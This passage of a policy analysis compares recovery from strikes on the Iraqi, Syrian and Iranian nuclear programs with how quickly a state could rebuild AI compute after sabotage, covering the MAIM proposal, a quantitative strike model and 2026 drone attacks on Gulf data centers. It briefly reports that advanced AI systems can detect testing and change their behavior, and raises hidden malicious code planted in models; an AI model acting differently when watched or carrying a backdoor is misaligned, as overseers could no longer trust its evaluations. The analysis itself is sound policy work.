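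The best evidence on whether continued pressure prevents rebuilding is the difference between Iraq after 1981 and Iraq after 1991. Saddam was in power both times, and Jafar's generation of scientists was still there. In 1991 they knew far more about enrichment than in 1981 and depended less on buying a complete plant from abroad. Yet they rebuilt nothing. The obvious difference is that after 1991 inspectors could search the country and sanctions limited what it could buy. But Iraq had also just lost a war, so the effect of inspections can't be separated from the effect of defeat.

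In the Second World War, the Allies kept up the pressure by attacking repeatedly. Their aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 but set back production by only a few months. When Germany then tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them in 1944. The Allies could keep attacking because Germany had only one such plant and they knew where it was.

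Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute expects Iran to rebuild in small hidden sites or deep underground, and thinks further strikes and covert action may be needed for years. But bombing and inspections are hard to combine. Iran, for example, has refused to let inspectors back into its bombed sites. An attacker who relies on repeated strikes may therefore lose both the kind of pressure that worked in Iraq and the information needed to choose the next target.

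**Resolve.** The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that an attack is "highly likely" to cause a nationalist upsurge among a program's scientists, according to the TRT World opinion article *Nuclear nationalism*. He quotes an Iraqi who said that colleagues were practically lining up to join after the 1981 raid, and he thinks their commitment was worth more to Saddam than the reactor. Iraq's later record only partly supports this, because the enlarged program still missed most of its deadlines. No similar surge is known in Syria, though outsiders know little about its scientists.

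Blaming Syria's failure to rebuild on its leaders' lack of resolve is circular if the only evidence for that lack is that they didn't rebuild. Iraq is better evidence because captured records show what Saddam wanted. He tried to keep his scientists together after 1991 and still had no program. Determined leaders may be necessary for recovery, but in Iraq they were not enough.

A Stimson Center analysis distinguishes between using force to deny a state the means to build a bomb and using it to change the regime, on the theory that the regime drives the program. None of the older cases tests the regime-change approach well, because Iraq had no known weapons program left to stop when the United States overthrew Saddam in 2003, and neither did Syria when its government fell.

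### Old findings and the strikes on Iran

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps argued that bombing Iran would probably achieve less than bombing Iraq or Syria had, because Iran had spread its program over many sites, might have secret ones, and depended less on foreign suppliers. They also thought an attack unlikely, because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. That had changed by June 2025, after the two exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024.

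The first of their obstacles was smaller than they expected. Israel and the United States had enough aircraft and heavy bombs to hit all of Iran's main enrichment sites within nine days. The other two have been harder to overcome, since inspectors still can't locate one declared enrichment plant and Iran doesn't have to buy its centrifuges abroad.

Commentators have nevertheless drawn opposite lessons from the same history. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability in the* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) criticizes Israel's policy but accepts that the 1981 and 2007 strikes set back "nascent" programs. The BESA Center claims that Israel set back Iraq's bomb "by decades", but this credits the 1981 raid with the effects of the Gulf War and the inspections that followed it.

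At the other extreme, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes from Iran that air wars alone cannot eliminate a nuclear program. That holds for Iran so far and for Iraq, but Israel appears to have ended Syria's plutonium program with a single air raid. 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned?* takes the middle position that strikes work best against programs at an early stage and can also backfire.

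The early-stage rule is consistent with Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the successful attacks came well before a bomb was close. They pointed out that attacks at this stage also have the weakest justification in international law. The delay is also hardest to measure at this stage, because a program that is years from a bomb may fail on its own.

The target that matters most also changes as a program matures. In 2003 Michael Knights of the Washington Institute proposed "bottleneck" targeting, or bombing whatever would be hardest to replace. He named the Bushehr reactor and the Isfahan plant that makes uranium gas for centrifuges, and estimated that losing them would delay an Iranian bomb by at least a few years. By the time Israel destroyed a conversion plant at Isfahan in June 2025, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% no longer depended on it.

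## How long it might take to replace destroyed AI computing power

No one has yet destroyed a frontier AI program, meaning a company's or state's effort to build the most capable AI models of its time. Estimates of how quickly such a program could replace its compute (the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them) are therefore based on less evidence than the nuclear cases provide. They rely on calculations and on a few cloud data centers that Iran damaged in the Gulf in 2026. The calculations suggest that a country could lose most of its AI chips and fall less than a year behind, as long as new chips kept arriving and someone kept paying for buildings to put them in. The Gulf attacks are a first, limited test of whether anyone would keep paying.

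### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to banks and other businesses. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on a large data center. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS said the strikes had damaged buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting had caused more damage.

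AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with several "availability zones" that back one another up. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, this design protects customers against a fire or power cut in one zone. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which most backup plans had not allowed for. The third zone kept running, though some of its services were impaired, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*.

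The worst-hit building seems to have lost few computers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* relays Business Insider's account of an internal AWS document, which lists 14 racks (cabinets of servers) out of operation there and five more affected. Water had leaked in and the cooling had failed. The document describes the hit on the second building as indirect, although AWS had said publicly that drones "directly struck" both. If the rack count is close to complete, the servers were easier to replace than the building, its power supply and its cooling, which delayed the repair.

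At the end of April, AWS still expected recovery in the UAE to take several months and listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones. In the statement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, AWS said it was still working on the other two zones and replacing damaged infrastructure, but gave no date for finishing. The Bahrain region was offline, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026), and AWS promised only another update in early 2027.

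Further attacks interrupted the work. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a fire broke out at a site linked to AWS there on 1 April. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

Many customers recovered much faster than the buildings did. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another AWS region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored. The business newsletter EnterpriseAM moved its website and restored the missing data from local copies while the app and contact center of the bank ADCB were still down. As with the nuclear cases, the delay depends on the goal. A well-prepared customer lost about a day, the damaged sites were not fully restored after more than six months, and some customers lost their data permanently.

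### Why a training cluster is different

These outages are weak evidence about how quickly an AI lab could recover, and the differences don't all point the same way.

The equipment is harder to replace. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write for the Modern War Institute that training a large model can take more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in one densely packed cluster. A GPU rack can draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors. Converting an ordinary data center to hold GPU racks means overhauling its cooling, which may not be practical.

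A lab would also have trouble moving its work elsewhere. Careem could move overnight because it needed only a small share of AWS's capacity elsewhere. A lab that lost 100,000 GPUs would need another cluster of about that size, and somebody else would probably be using it.

A lab is less vulnerable to permanent data loss, however. The worst permanent loss in the Gulf was customer records that existed nowhere else. A lab's most valuable file contains the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the lab can keep copies in several places. If the cluster were destroyed, work on the next model would stop, but the lab could still have its last one.

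Amazon also had little reason to hurry. It could serve many of its Gulf customers from other regions, and the damaged sites were still within range of Iranian drones. A government that believed it was racing a rival would accept expenses and risks that a cloud company would not, so Amazon's repair time in the Gulf is a poor guide to how fast such a government could rebuild.

Meanwhile, Amazon kept building elsewhere. Haranas reports that it has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure, and that it unveiled plans for a $6 billion campus in Louisiana a few weeks before the September announcement. Amazon will probably end the year with far more computing power than it had at the start, even if it restores nothing in the Gulf.

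### A model of strikes on whole countries

One researcher has built a quantitative model, here called the strike model, that applies this logic to the United States and China. MAIM is a proposal that states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects, and the model estimates how long that sabotage would delay them. It covers attacks on compute but not on people, and its estimated delays assume that the political decision to strike has already been made.

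The model starts with a target, the amount of "effective compute" needed to train an AI system of a given ability. Effective compute combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the software that runs on them. A lab that learns to train an equally good system with half the computation doubles its effective compute, even with the same chips. The targets correspond to milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These milestones include an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and, beyond that, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work.

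The model then forecasts how much compute each country will have. It takes the global total from a forecast by Romeo Dean and divides it between countries and sites using data from the research group Epoch AI. In the model, China's share of the world's compute falls from about 14% to about 9% by the time of the strike, because the model assumes that the United States will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and remote access to chips.

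The estimate of software progress comes from the AI Futures Project's own model, in which more compute leads to better algorithms. Researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AI systems that help with the research. A strike therefore shrinks the defender's next training run and slows its search for more efficient methods.

Finally, the model removes compute on a chosen date and calculates how much later the country reaches each target. This setback is the difference between two forecast dates, one with the loss and one without it.

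| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest data centers only | 50% to 90% of existing compute | Very little delay |
| Supply chain only | Plants that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times longer, but much less once most of the needed chips are installed |
| Both together | Existing compute and the plants | About the same peak, but the strike stays effective for longer |
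| Both, then continuing attacks | 90% of existing compute, then 90% of what is added each month | Much the longest delay |

The author suggests treating a kinetic attack on AI as a delay of roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produced a delay of more than three years. Early attacks cause longer delays because fewer chips exist, so cutting off production matters more. But early on, a government would have the least evidence that its rival was close to anything dangerous.

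Even this would take a very large operation. The author expects several dozen targets, and each might need several hits because a site can have many halls and its own power connection. Nobody has tried anything close to this. Iran hit a handful of data centers in the Gulf, none of which is known to have been training a frontier model.

### Why losing most of the chips may cost only months

A simple calculation explains why strikes on data centers do so little in the model. It is an illustration and leaves out software. Suppose a country's compute doubles every *d* months, a strike destroys a share *f* of it, and new chips keep arriving exactly as planned. Without the strike, compute after *t* months would be 2^(t/d) times what it was on the day of the attack. With the strike, it is that amount minus *f*. The country then reaches any given level of compute later than it would have, by

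delay = d × log2(1 + f × 2^(−t/d))

where *t* is the number of months after the attack at which it would otherwise have reached that level. The shortfall stays the same size while the total keeps doubling, so it matters less and less.

The table uses a doubling time of ten months. The last column assumes that no new chips arrive for a year and that supply then resumes where it left off, which adds a full year to the delay.

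| Level of compute | Reached without a strike | Delay if 50% is destroyed | Delay if 90% is destroyed | 90% destroyed, no new chips for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on the day of the attack | At once | 6 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| Twice as much | After 10 months | 3 months | 5 months | 17 months |
| Four times as much | After 20 months | 2 months | 3 months | 15 months |

Even destroying every chip would delay the first level by only ten months, because the country would add as much compute in that time as it had lost. A ten-month doubling time is also a fairly cautious assumption, since published estimates for the world's AI compute have put it at roughly seven to ten months. If compute doubles every seven months, losing 90% of it would delay the first level by about six and a half months, and a level otherwise reached after 20 months by little more than one month.

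These delays are much shorter than the one to five years the author gives, because most of the model's longer delays come from attacks on supply. If an attacker destroyed 90% of the chips and also stopped production for three years, the formula would give a delay of 45 months at the first level and 39 months for a level due after 20 months, both within the author's range.

### How long chips, buildings and power take

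How long supply would stop depends on what the attacker hits, because the parts of a data center take very different times to replace.

The strike model's author says that ten or fewer plants make and package the chips for frontier AI, and estimates that destroying them would stop more than 90% of new compute for years. Making an AI chip takes several months, but building and equipping a new factory of this kind usually takes several years. As long as the factories survive, a country that lost its chips would keep receiving the ones it had already ordered. The factories are busy, so to get many more it would have to outbid or displace other buyers.

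Buildings can go up faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had put a cluster of 100,000 GPUs into operation in 122 days, inside an existing factory in Memphis. A new campus usually takes longer. Officials announced the UAE's 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of the campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, were due in the last quarter of 2026, 17 to 19 months after the announcement.

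The power supply may take the longest to replace. Vogt and Kollars expect that a single training run could soon need up to a gigawatt, enough for a city. New grid connections, large transformers and gas turbines can each take years to obtain, which is why some developers plan their own power stations. A strike that destroyed the substation could leave the defender with thousands of working chips and nowhere to run them, whereas a defender who lost the data halls but kept the power supply would still have a valuable site to rebuild on.

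In that case the chips are idle rather than lost, and workers could move them to another site with power. The strike model's percentages don't separate idle chips from lost ones. The damage in the UAE suggests the difference matters, since few racks are known to have been hit, but the region was still not working normally more than six months later.

A country can order chips, buildings and power at the same time, so the delay depends on the slowest item that the attack forces it to start again. A data center already under construction elsewhere would avoid this delay, unless the attacker finds it too. Stocks of spare parts would also help, and EnterpriseAM lists them among the ways Gulf operators could recover quickly.

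### Giving one lab everything that survives

In the strike model, the government can offset much of the damage by reallocating nine tenths of the country's surviving compute, and of everything built afterwards, to the leading AI lab. The lab stops serving customers, work that had used 37% of its frontier compute, and puts all its chips into research. In the model, these steps nearly cancel the effect of a strike on both data centers and the supply chain. After a strike on the supply chain alone, the lab could end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

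The formula shows how a strike could let the leading lab double its compute sooner than it otherwise would. Suppose the lab had a quarter of the country's compute and a strike destroyed 90% of the total, with new supply untouched and a doubling time of ten months. If the government then gave the lab 90% of the surviving compute and of new supply, the lab would be back at its old level in a little over two months, instead of the nine it would take if it kept its quarter share. It would have twice its old compute after about five months, compared with ten if there had been no strike.

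The surviving chips would be less useful than they seem. An attacker would target the biggest sites first, so the remaining chips would be scattered among small ones. A lab could use them to run experiments and AI research assistants, but it would struggle to link them into a single large training run. It would also have to take over machines that other companies had set up for their own software.

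It is also uncertain what the government would have done without a strike. The author expects that fear of a rival would push governments toward nationalizing compute whether or not anybody attacked. If the government would have concentrated its compute anyway, that concentration doesn't count as recovery from the strike, and the delay goes back to nine months.

### Would anyone keep building?

The strike model assumes that the country keeps building on its original schedule. Its author says the results describe a government determined to keep racing despite sabotage, spending whatever it takes. In practice, the author expects an attack to scare off private money, because investors and insurers don't like building "billion dollar test targets".

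The assumed growth rate after a strike matters more than the share of chips destroyed. If investors became more cautious after a strike that destroyed 90% of the chips, and compute doubled every 20 months instead of every ten, the country would reach four times its pre-attack level about 26 months late, compared with three months in the table. Slower growth alone would cause 20 of those 26 months of delay.

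In late October 2026, EnterpriseAM reported that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued since the strikes, despite further bursts of fighting. In *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), from the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, an Oracle executive said the company would have added "a couple of new ones" in the region over the previous six months and preferred not to say where all its sites were. Microsoft said in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

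But building now costs more. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, a Greek business paper, reported in December, citing the Financial Times, that political-violence insurance had become up to 20 times more expensive. During refinancing talks, the French bank Natixis asked the developer of two data centers used by Google in Dammam, Saudi Arabia, to buy extra cover. It cost several percent of the insured value, compared with under 1% before the war. A broker said a project that could get $250 million of war cover a year earlier now struggled to find more than $50 million.

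Some companies are also holding back from new commitments. Tahir Gok, a consultant on Gulf data centers, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its share of the UAE campus more than a year after the campus was announced. Investors had already spent money on the projects under way in March 2026, so the survival of those projects is weaker evidence of how investors would treat a new site.

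The Gulf evidence supports the strike model's assumption for a small attack during a boom. Iran's drones destroyed a tiny part of the region's planned capacity, and companies still expected strong demand. A strike that destroyed 90% of a country's AI compute would probably come with a wider war, in which rebuilding would compete with the military for power, steel and workers. The state might still pay for it. The author points out that a government that sees AI infrastructure as important enough for a rival to bomb may also see it as important enough to fund.

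The defender also needs somewhere safe to build. After the Gulf strikes, Amazon could build in Louisiana. A country under continuing attack could build safely only on allied territory or underground, which is why the model's continuing-attack scenario has by far the longest delays. But to cause those delays, an attacker would have to keep striking a major power for years.

### Software and scattered sites

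The model's results also depend on the software forecast. The author says the results hold only "so long as an intelligence explosion dynamic holds", that is, as long as AI systems speed up their own improvement. If efficiency improved more slowly than the AI Futures Project's model assumes, the defender would need to replace more of its lost hardware before reaching the target, and the delays would probably be longer.

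Existing algorithms would survive a strike on data centers, much as centrifuge know-how survived the strikes on Natanz. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that progress in algorithms and hardware does not depend on large clusters in particular places. That is true of ideas people already have, but finding new ones probably takes compute, as in the strike model. How much it takes is one of the larger uncertainties in forecasts of this kind.

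The model also assumes that future compute will stay concentrated in a few dozen large sites, which keeps the list of targets manageable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate its compute further, pooling chips in clusters of 100,000 GPUs or more so that at least one Chinese lab can keep up. By contrast, UAE officials are considering replacing the single 26-square-kilometer campus near Abu Dhabi with data centers spread across the country, so that a few drones or missiles couldn't disrupt all of it, according to a Reuters report cited by EnterpriseAM. The first phase, Stargate UAE, would stay on one site. Dispersal would give a later attacker more targets, and an attack would probably destroy a smaller share of compute, but it might also make the largest training runs harder.

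## Where the nuclear cases carry over to AI programs and where they do not

Calculations of how fast a country could replace its chips leave out much of what its government, companies and scientists would do after an attack. The attacks on Iraq and Iran are an obvious source of evidence about such responses. Writers on AI policy cite them mostly to show that states sabotage rivals' technology, and hardly ever to judge how fast the target recovered. On that question, the nuclear record carries over fairly well for suppliers and expertise. It carries over badly for secrecy and the value of a delay, because a bomb is a fixed goal, while AI developers are trying to stay ahead of one another.

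### Who cites the attacks, and for what

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. They compare covert sabotage, such as hackers spoiling a training run, to Stuxnet.

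Three months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) added a second comparison in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describing MAIM as preemption analogous to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts".

Two other works cite only the cyberattack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's program among past cases of states sabotaging rivals' military technology, along with Allied sabotage in the Second World War and American hacking of North Korea's program. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Stuxnet as a precedent for the cyberattacks that AI could make more common, and says only that the worm "potentially" set Iran back.

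None of these comparisons involves the Osirak raid or concerns rebuilding. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, MAIM's best-known critics, compares the proposal with the nuclear standoff between superpowers and mentions neither Iraq nor Iran.

### The argument for MAIM and the objections

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if one state alone had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces, so its rivals could not rely on its promises. The danger would be greatest during what they call an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems design their own successors without human help. A small lead might then become permanent, or people might lose control of the technology. Rivals would therefore threaten to wreck the project first.

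Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would be believable because data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips "for months or years". They want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, discuss which projects they would attack, and avoid hardening their data centers in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

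Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such attacks would work. The owner could rebuild destroyed data centers, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites. They also doubt that anyone would know when to attack, since AI improves gradually and a leader could advance in small steps that never justify a strike. The attacker would also take a huge risk. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

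Hendrycks and Khoja report two further objections. Jason Ross Arnold points out that states can see little of their rivals' AI work and that a sudden jump in ability could surprise them. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues argue that a state that stops under threat loses its program, just as it would in an attack, so it has little reason to stop.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. On timing, they answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years, which leaves time to act, and that vague threats can also deter. They tell Rehman that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming methods.

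That last answer is a large concession. It makes MAIM a way of delaying and burdening a rival, so its value depends on how long the delay lasts. Iran's record also mostly supports Rehman. After saboteurs cut the power at Natanz in 2021, Iran began enriching to 60% and continued for four years under the threat of more attacks. It accepted its tightest limits in the 2015 deal, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The exception may be 2003, when Iran stopped its weapons program some months after American troops invaded Iraq, though fear of attack is only one possible reason.

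Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, later estimated probabilities for the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage the American effort, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

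Delaney counts sabotage only if it delays American AI by at least six months. American agencies think the 2025 strikes added roughly that much to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, and the strikes took two air forces and the heaviest conventional bombs in the American arsenal. The growth formula in the previous section implies that attacks on data centers alone could easily cause a delay of less than six months if new chips kept arriving.

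### What Stuxnet is a precedent for

Stuxnet shows that a state can damage a rival's machines for months while their operators see nothing wrong. It is much weaker evidence that such sabotage causes a long delay, because Iran replaced most or all of the roughly 1,000 lost centrifuges within about six months, and its output of enriched uranium rose during that time.

Hackers who spoiled a training run would probably do less lasting harm. The company would lose time, electricity and the use of its chips during the run, but it would still have the chips, the code and the data. Once it found the tampering, it could restart from a copy saved before it happened.

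Finding the sabotage is the hard part, and doubt about a model might do more harm than the spoiled training run. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States unable to trust them for military work. Something similar may have happened on a small scale at Natanz, where the Institute for Science and International Security thought Stuxnet had shaken the Iranians' confidence. Engineers could check a new centrifuge by running it, but testing a model proves less. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that today's most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior.

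### Who attacked whom

Israel and the United States attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons. MAIM asks states to threaten rivals that could answer with them.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, but they think either might accept the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Delaney also sees a practical obstacle for China. If it fired conventional long-range missiles at American soil, Washington would not know they were conventional.

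The attackers in Iraq and Iran were also ahead of their targets. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) think war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, is unlikely. They think it is more likely if a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than if it is trying to prevent one. The raids of 1981 and 2025 fit the more likely pattern, because Israel was protecting its position as the only nuclear power in its region. MAIM's central scenario doesn't fit that pattern, because the attacker is a state that has fallen behind the leader.

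An American attack on China's AI program would look more like Osirak in this respect, as long as the United States was still ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for a Washington think tank, urges Washington to rehearse how, and in what circumstances, it might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops AGI first. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI may not be a single event or visible from outside, so an attacker might not know whether it was early or late, whereas Israel knew that the Osirak reactor had not started operating.

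Other analysts would focus on surviving an attack. In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

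This conflicts with Hendrycks and Khoja, who would treat a rival that hardened its program and refused to negotiate as having shown hostile intent. Fordow's depth and late disclosure raised suspicion abroad, and the United States bombed it in 2025. The lesson for AI is uncertain because Iran had also hidden the plant. A company that reinforced a publicly known data center might alarm its rivals less.

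### Equipment and suppliers

Iraq depended on France for its reactor, while Iran could make its own centrifuges. AI developers are closer to Iraq's position. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. A country that lost its data centers and the main chip plants at the same time would have almost nobody to buy replacement chips from.

But unlike a supplier who builds one reactor for one customer, a chip plant keeps producing for everyone, and its owners want to sell. A country that lost only its data centers could order new chips, and American companies would probably be among the first to get them. Chinese companies would be worse off, since export controls already limit what they can buy.

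An attacker would also be more reluctant to hit these plants. Israel and the United States did not depend on the Iranian workshops they bombed, but destroying the main chip plants would cut off much of the world from advanced chips, possibly including the attacker's own AI companies.

### What survives an attack

Iran's 60% uranium worries outsiders because it needs so little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The closest equivalent in AI is a model's weights, which are much easier to save from a strike. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that someone can compress a single copy and carry it away. Rubble in a tunnel can cut Iran off from its uranium, but a company that has copied its weights elsewhere would still have them after an attack.

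However, the weights are less useful than the uranium for the next step, because they are the finished product of the last training run. A company could keep improving the model and use it for research, but a much more capable successor would normally need another large run. The weights are also useless without chips, whereas a state that has made its bomb no longer needs the centrifuges. A company whose model survived could return to its old level almost as soon as it found enough chips to run it.

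Theft also works differently for AI, because someone who copies a model's weights leaves the owner with the original. American officials considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take the uranium, and Iran would then have lost it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A commenter on their article, defending MAIM, argues that theft is itself a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

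### Know-how

Killing scientists has not visibly ended any nuclear program. Iraq's program ended when defeat and inspections kept its scientists from working, and their skills then faded over years. Delaney lists repeated assassinations of leading AI researchers as a possible form of sabotage, which he ranks as more severe than cutting a data center's cables and less severe than missile strikes. No government is known to have tried such assassinations.

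AI expertise may be both more concentrated than nuclear expertise and easier to pass on. The Hoover Institution (2026) puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, and says that electricians and other skilled workers who can build data centers are much more numerous but still limited. Losing some of the elite engineers and scientists could hurt a company badly. But AI researchers move between companies, publish many of their methods and keep much of their work in code that others can read, so they could probably be replaced more easily than scientists in a secret weapons program.

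AI programs can depend on their hardware to do some of their engineering, which the nuclear programs of Iraq and Iran never did. Rendall and colleagues describe AI coding agents as already crucial to AI engineering. A lab that relies on them would lose part of its engineering capacity whenever it lost the chips that run them, whereas Iranian engineers could go on designing centrifuges after the bombing of Natanz. A large loss of chips is therefore more damaging to an AI program than the nuclear cases suggest, and becomes more so as AI systems do more of the research.

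### Hiding the work

The coalition did not bomb Iraq's centrifuge sites in 1991 because it hadn't found them. Iran has lost more than 100 cascades, but in principle it could finish enriching enough uranium for a bomb with a single cascade in a small building. Nuclear programs can shrink in this way because one bomb takes the same amount of uranium however many bombs other countries have.

A developer that wants to be at the frontier can't shrink its operations, because it needs about as many chips as its strongest rivals, and they keep adding more. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that today's large data centers are hard to put underground, and a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to disguise. Rebuilding at that scale would show up in satellite images much more clearly than a single hidden centrifuge cascade. Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers may learn to train models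 across many scattered sites or in concealed ones. If they do, attackers would lose some of this advantage. A state content with a less capable model could already hide more easily, since it would need fewer chips.

The work inside a data center is easier to hide than the work at a nuclear site. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that monitoring is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because companies develop AI inside commercial clouds. Analysts looking at Pickaxe Mountain can at least ask why Iran needs a tunnel there, but a data center has many ordinary uses, and from outside a training run may look much like work for paying customers. An attacker might find every large data center in a country without knowing which one mattered, and would then have to hit many of them or risk missing it.

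### Inspectors

Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how much uranium enriched to 60% it held. The attackers lost that source when Iran shut the inspectors out.

No international agency counts AI chips or watches training runs in this way. The attacker of an AI program would therefore have less information from inspectors to lose, and would depend instead on spies and intercepted communications. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most AI labs' security is lax enough for a capable state to get in. An attacked lab would surely try to tighten its security, just as Iraq learned to hide its nuclear program after 1981. Estimates of the setback would be even rougher than those for Iran, because nobody would have a verified count from before the attack.

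Inspections might still be possible if governments wanted them. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are, as well as AI-assisted inspections of data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* borrows the idea of breakout time and suggests that countries could lengthen it by dismantling data centers and chip plants under an agreement. The 2015 deal did something similar by cutting the number of centrifuges Iran could run. But chips last for years and do many jobs, so inspectors would have to check how people used them as well as count them. At Natanz, inspectors could learn much about how the centrifuges were used from the amount of uranium going in and coming out.

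### Resolve

The Osirak raid may have hastened Saddam Hussein's decision to build a bomb, but only because he had not yet committed himself to a program. The warning from 1981, that an attack can speed up the program it is meant to stop, therefore applies best to a state that is interested in the most advanced AI but not fully committed to it.

That may describe China. Rendall and colleagues write that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. CNAS says AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but isn't the guiding goal for China's AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. An American strike could settle the question by persuading Chinese leaders that the United States considers AI worth a war. In *Import AI 430* (2025), the AI executive Jack Clark discussed RAND's work on preventive attack and answered the question of whether the AI race makes war more likely with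 "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". A strike would be unusually effective at spreading that belief.

American companies are already competing about as hard as their money and chips allow, so an attack could add less to their ambition, but it might add a great deal to the government's. Delaney thinks hawks could win the argument in Washington if backing down looked weak, even if a negotiated settlement served American interests better. The United States might also respond first with military force, which Iraq was in no position to do against Israel in 1981.

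### Private companies and the state

Every nuclear program in these cases belonged to a government. Saddam could order Jafar back to work and fund him without asking investors. In the United States, as Delaney notes, independent private companies make many of the key decisions about AI, while China's leadership acts more like a single decision-maker.

Private ownership could slow recovery if investors and insurers stayed away, but it also has advantages that Iraq's program lacked. Several American companies work at the frontier, so others would keep running if one lost its main site. These companies earn money from customers and can build in other countries, as Amazon continued to do after Iran damaged its data centers in the Gulf. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China begins sabotaging American projects. Until then, threats may work less well, because the government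 that receives them doesn't run the projects it would have to stop.

### Whether a year matters more in AI

Delaying an Iranian bomb by six months did not change which country in the conflict had nuclear weapons. A bomb can deter a rival even if it arrives years after the rival's own. Pakistan's weapons were still worth having even though they came after India's first nuclear test in 1974.

The gaps between AI programs are much smaller than the delays under discussion. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. The table shows how a strike on the leader would change that gap. The last row assumes that the leader retaliates and delays the attacker by as much as it was delayed itself.

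| Setback to the leader | Setback to the attacker | Who is ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
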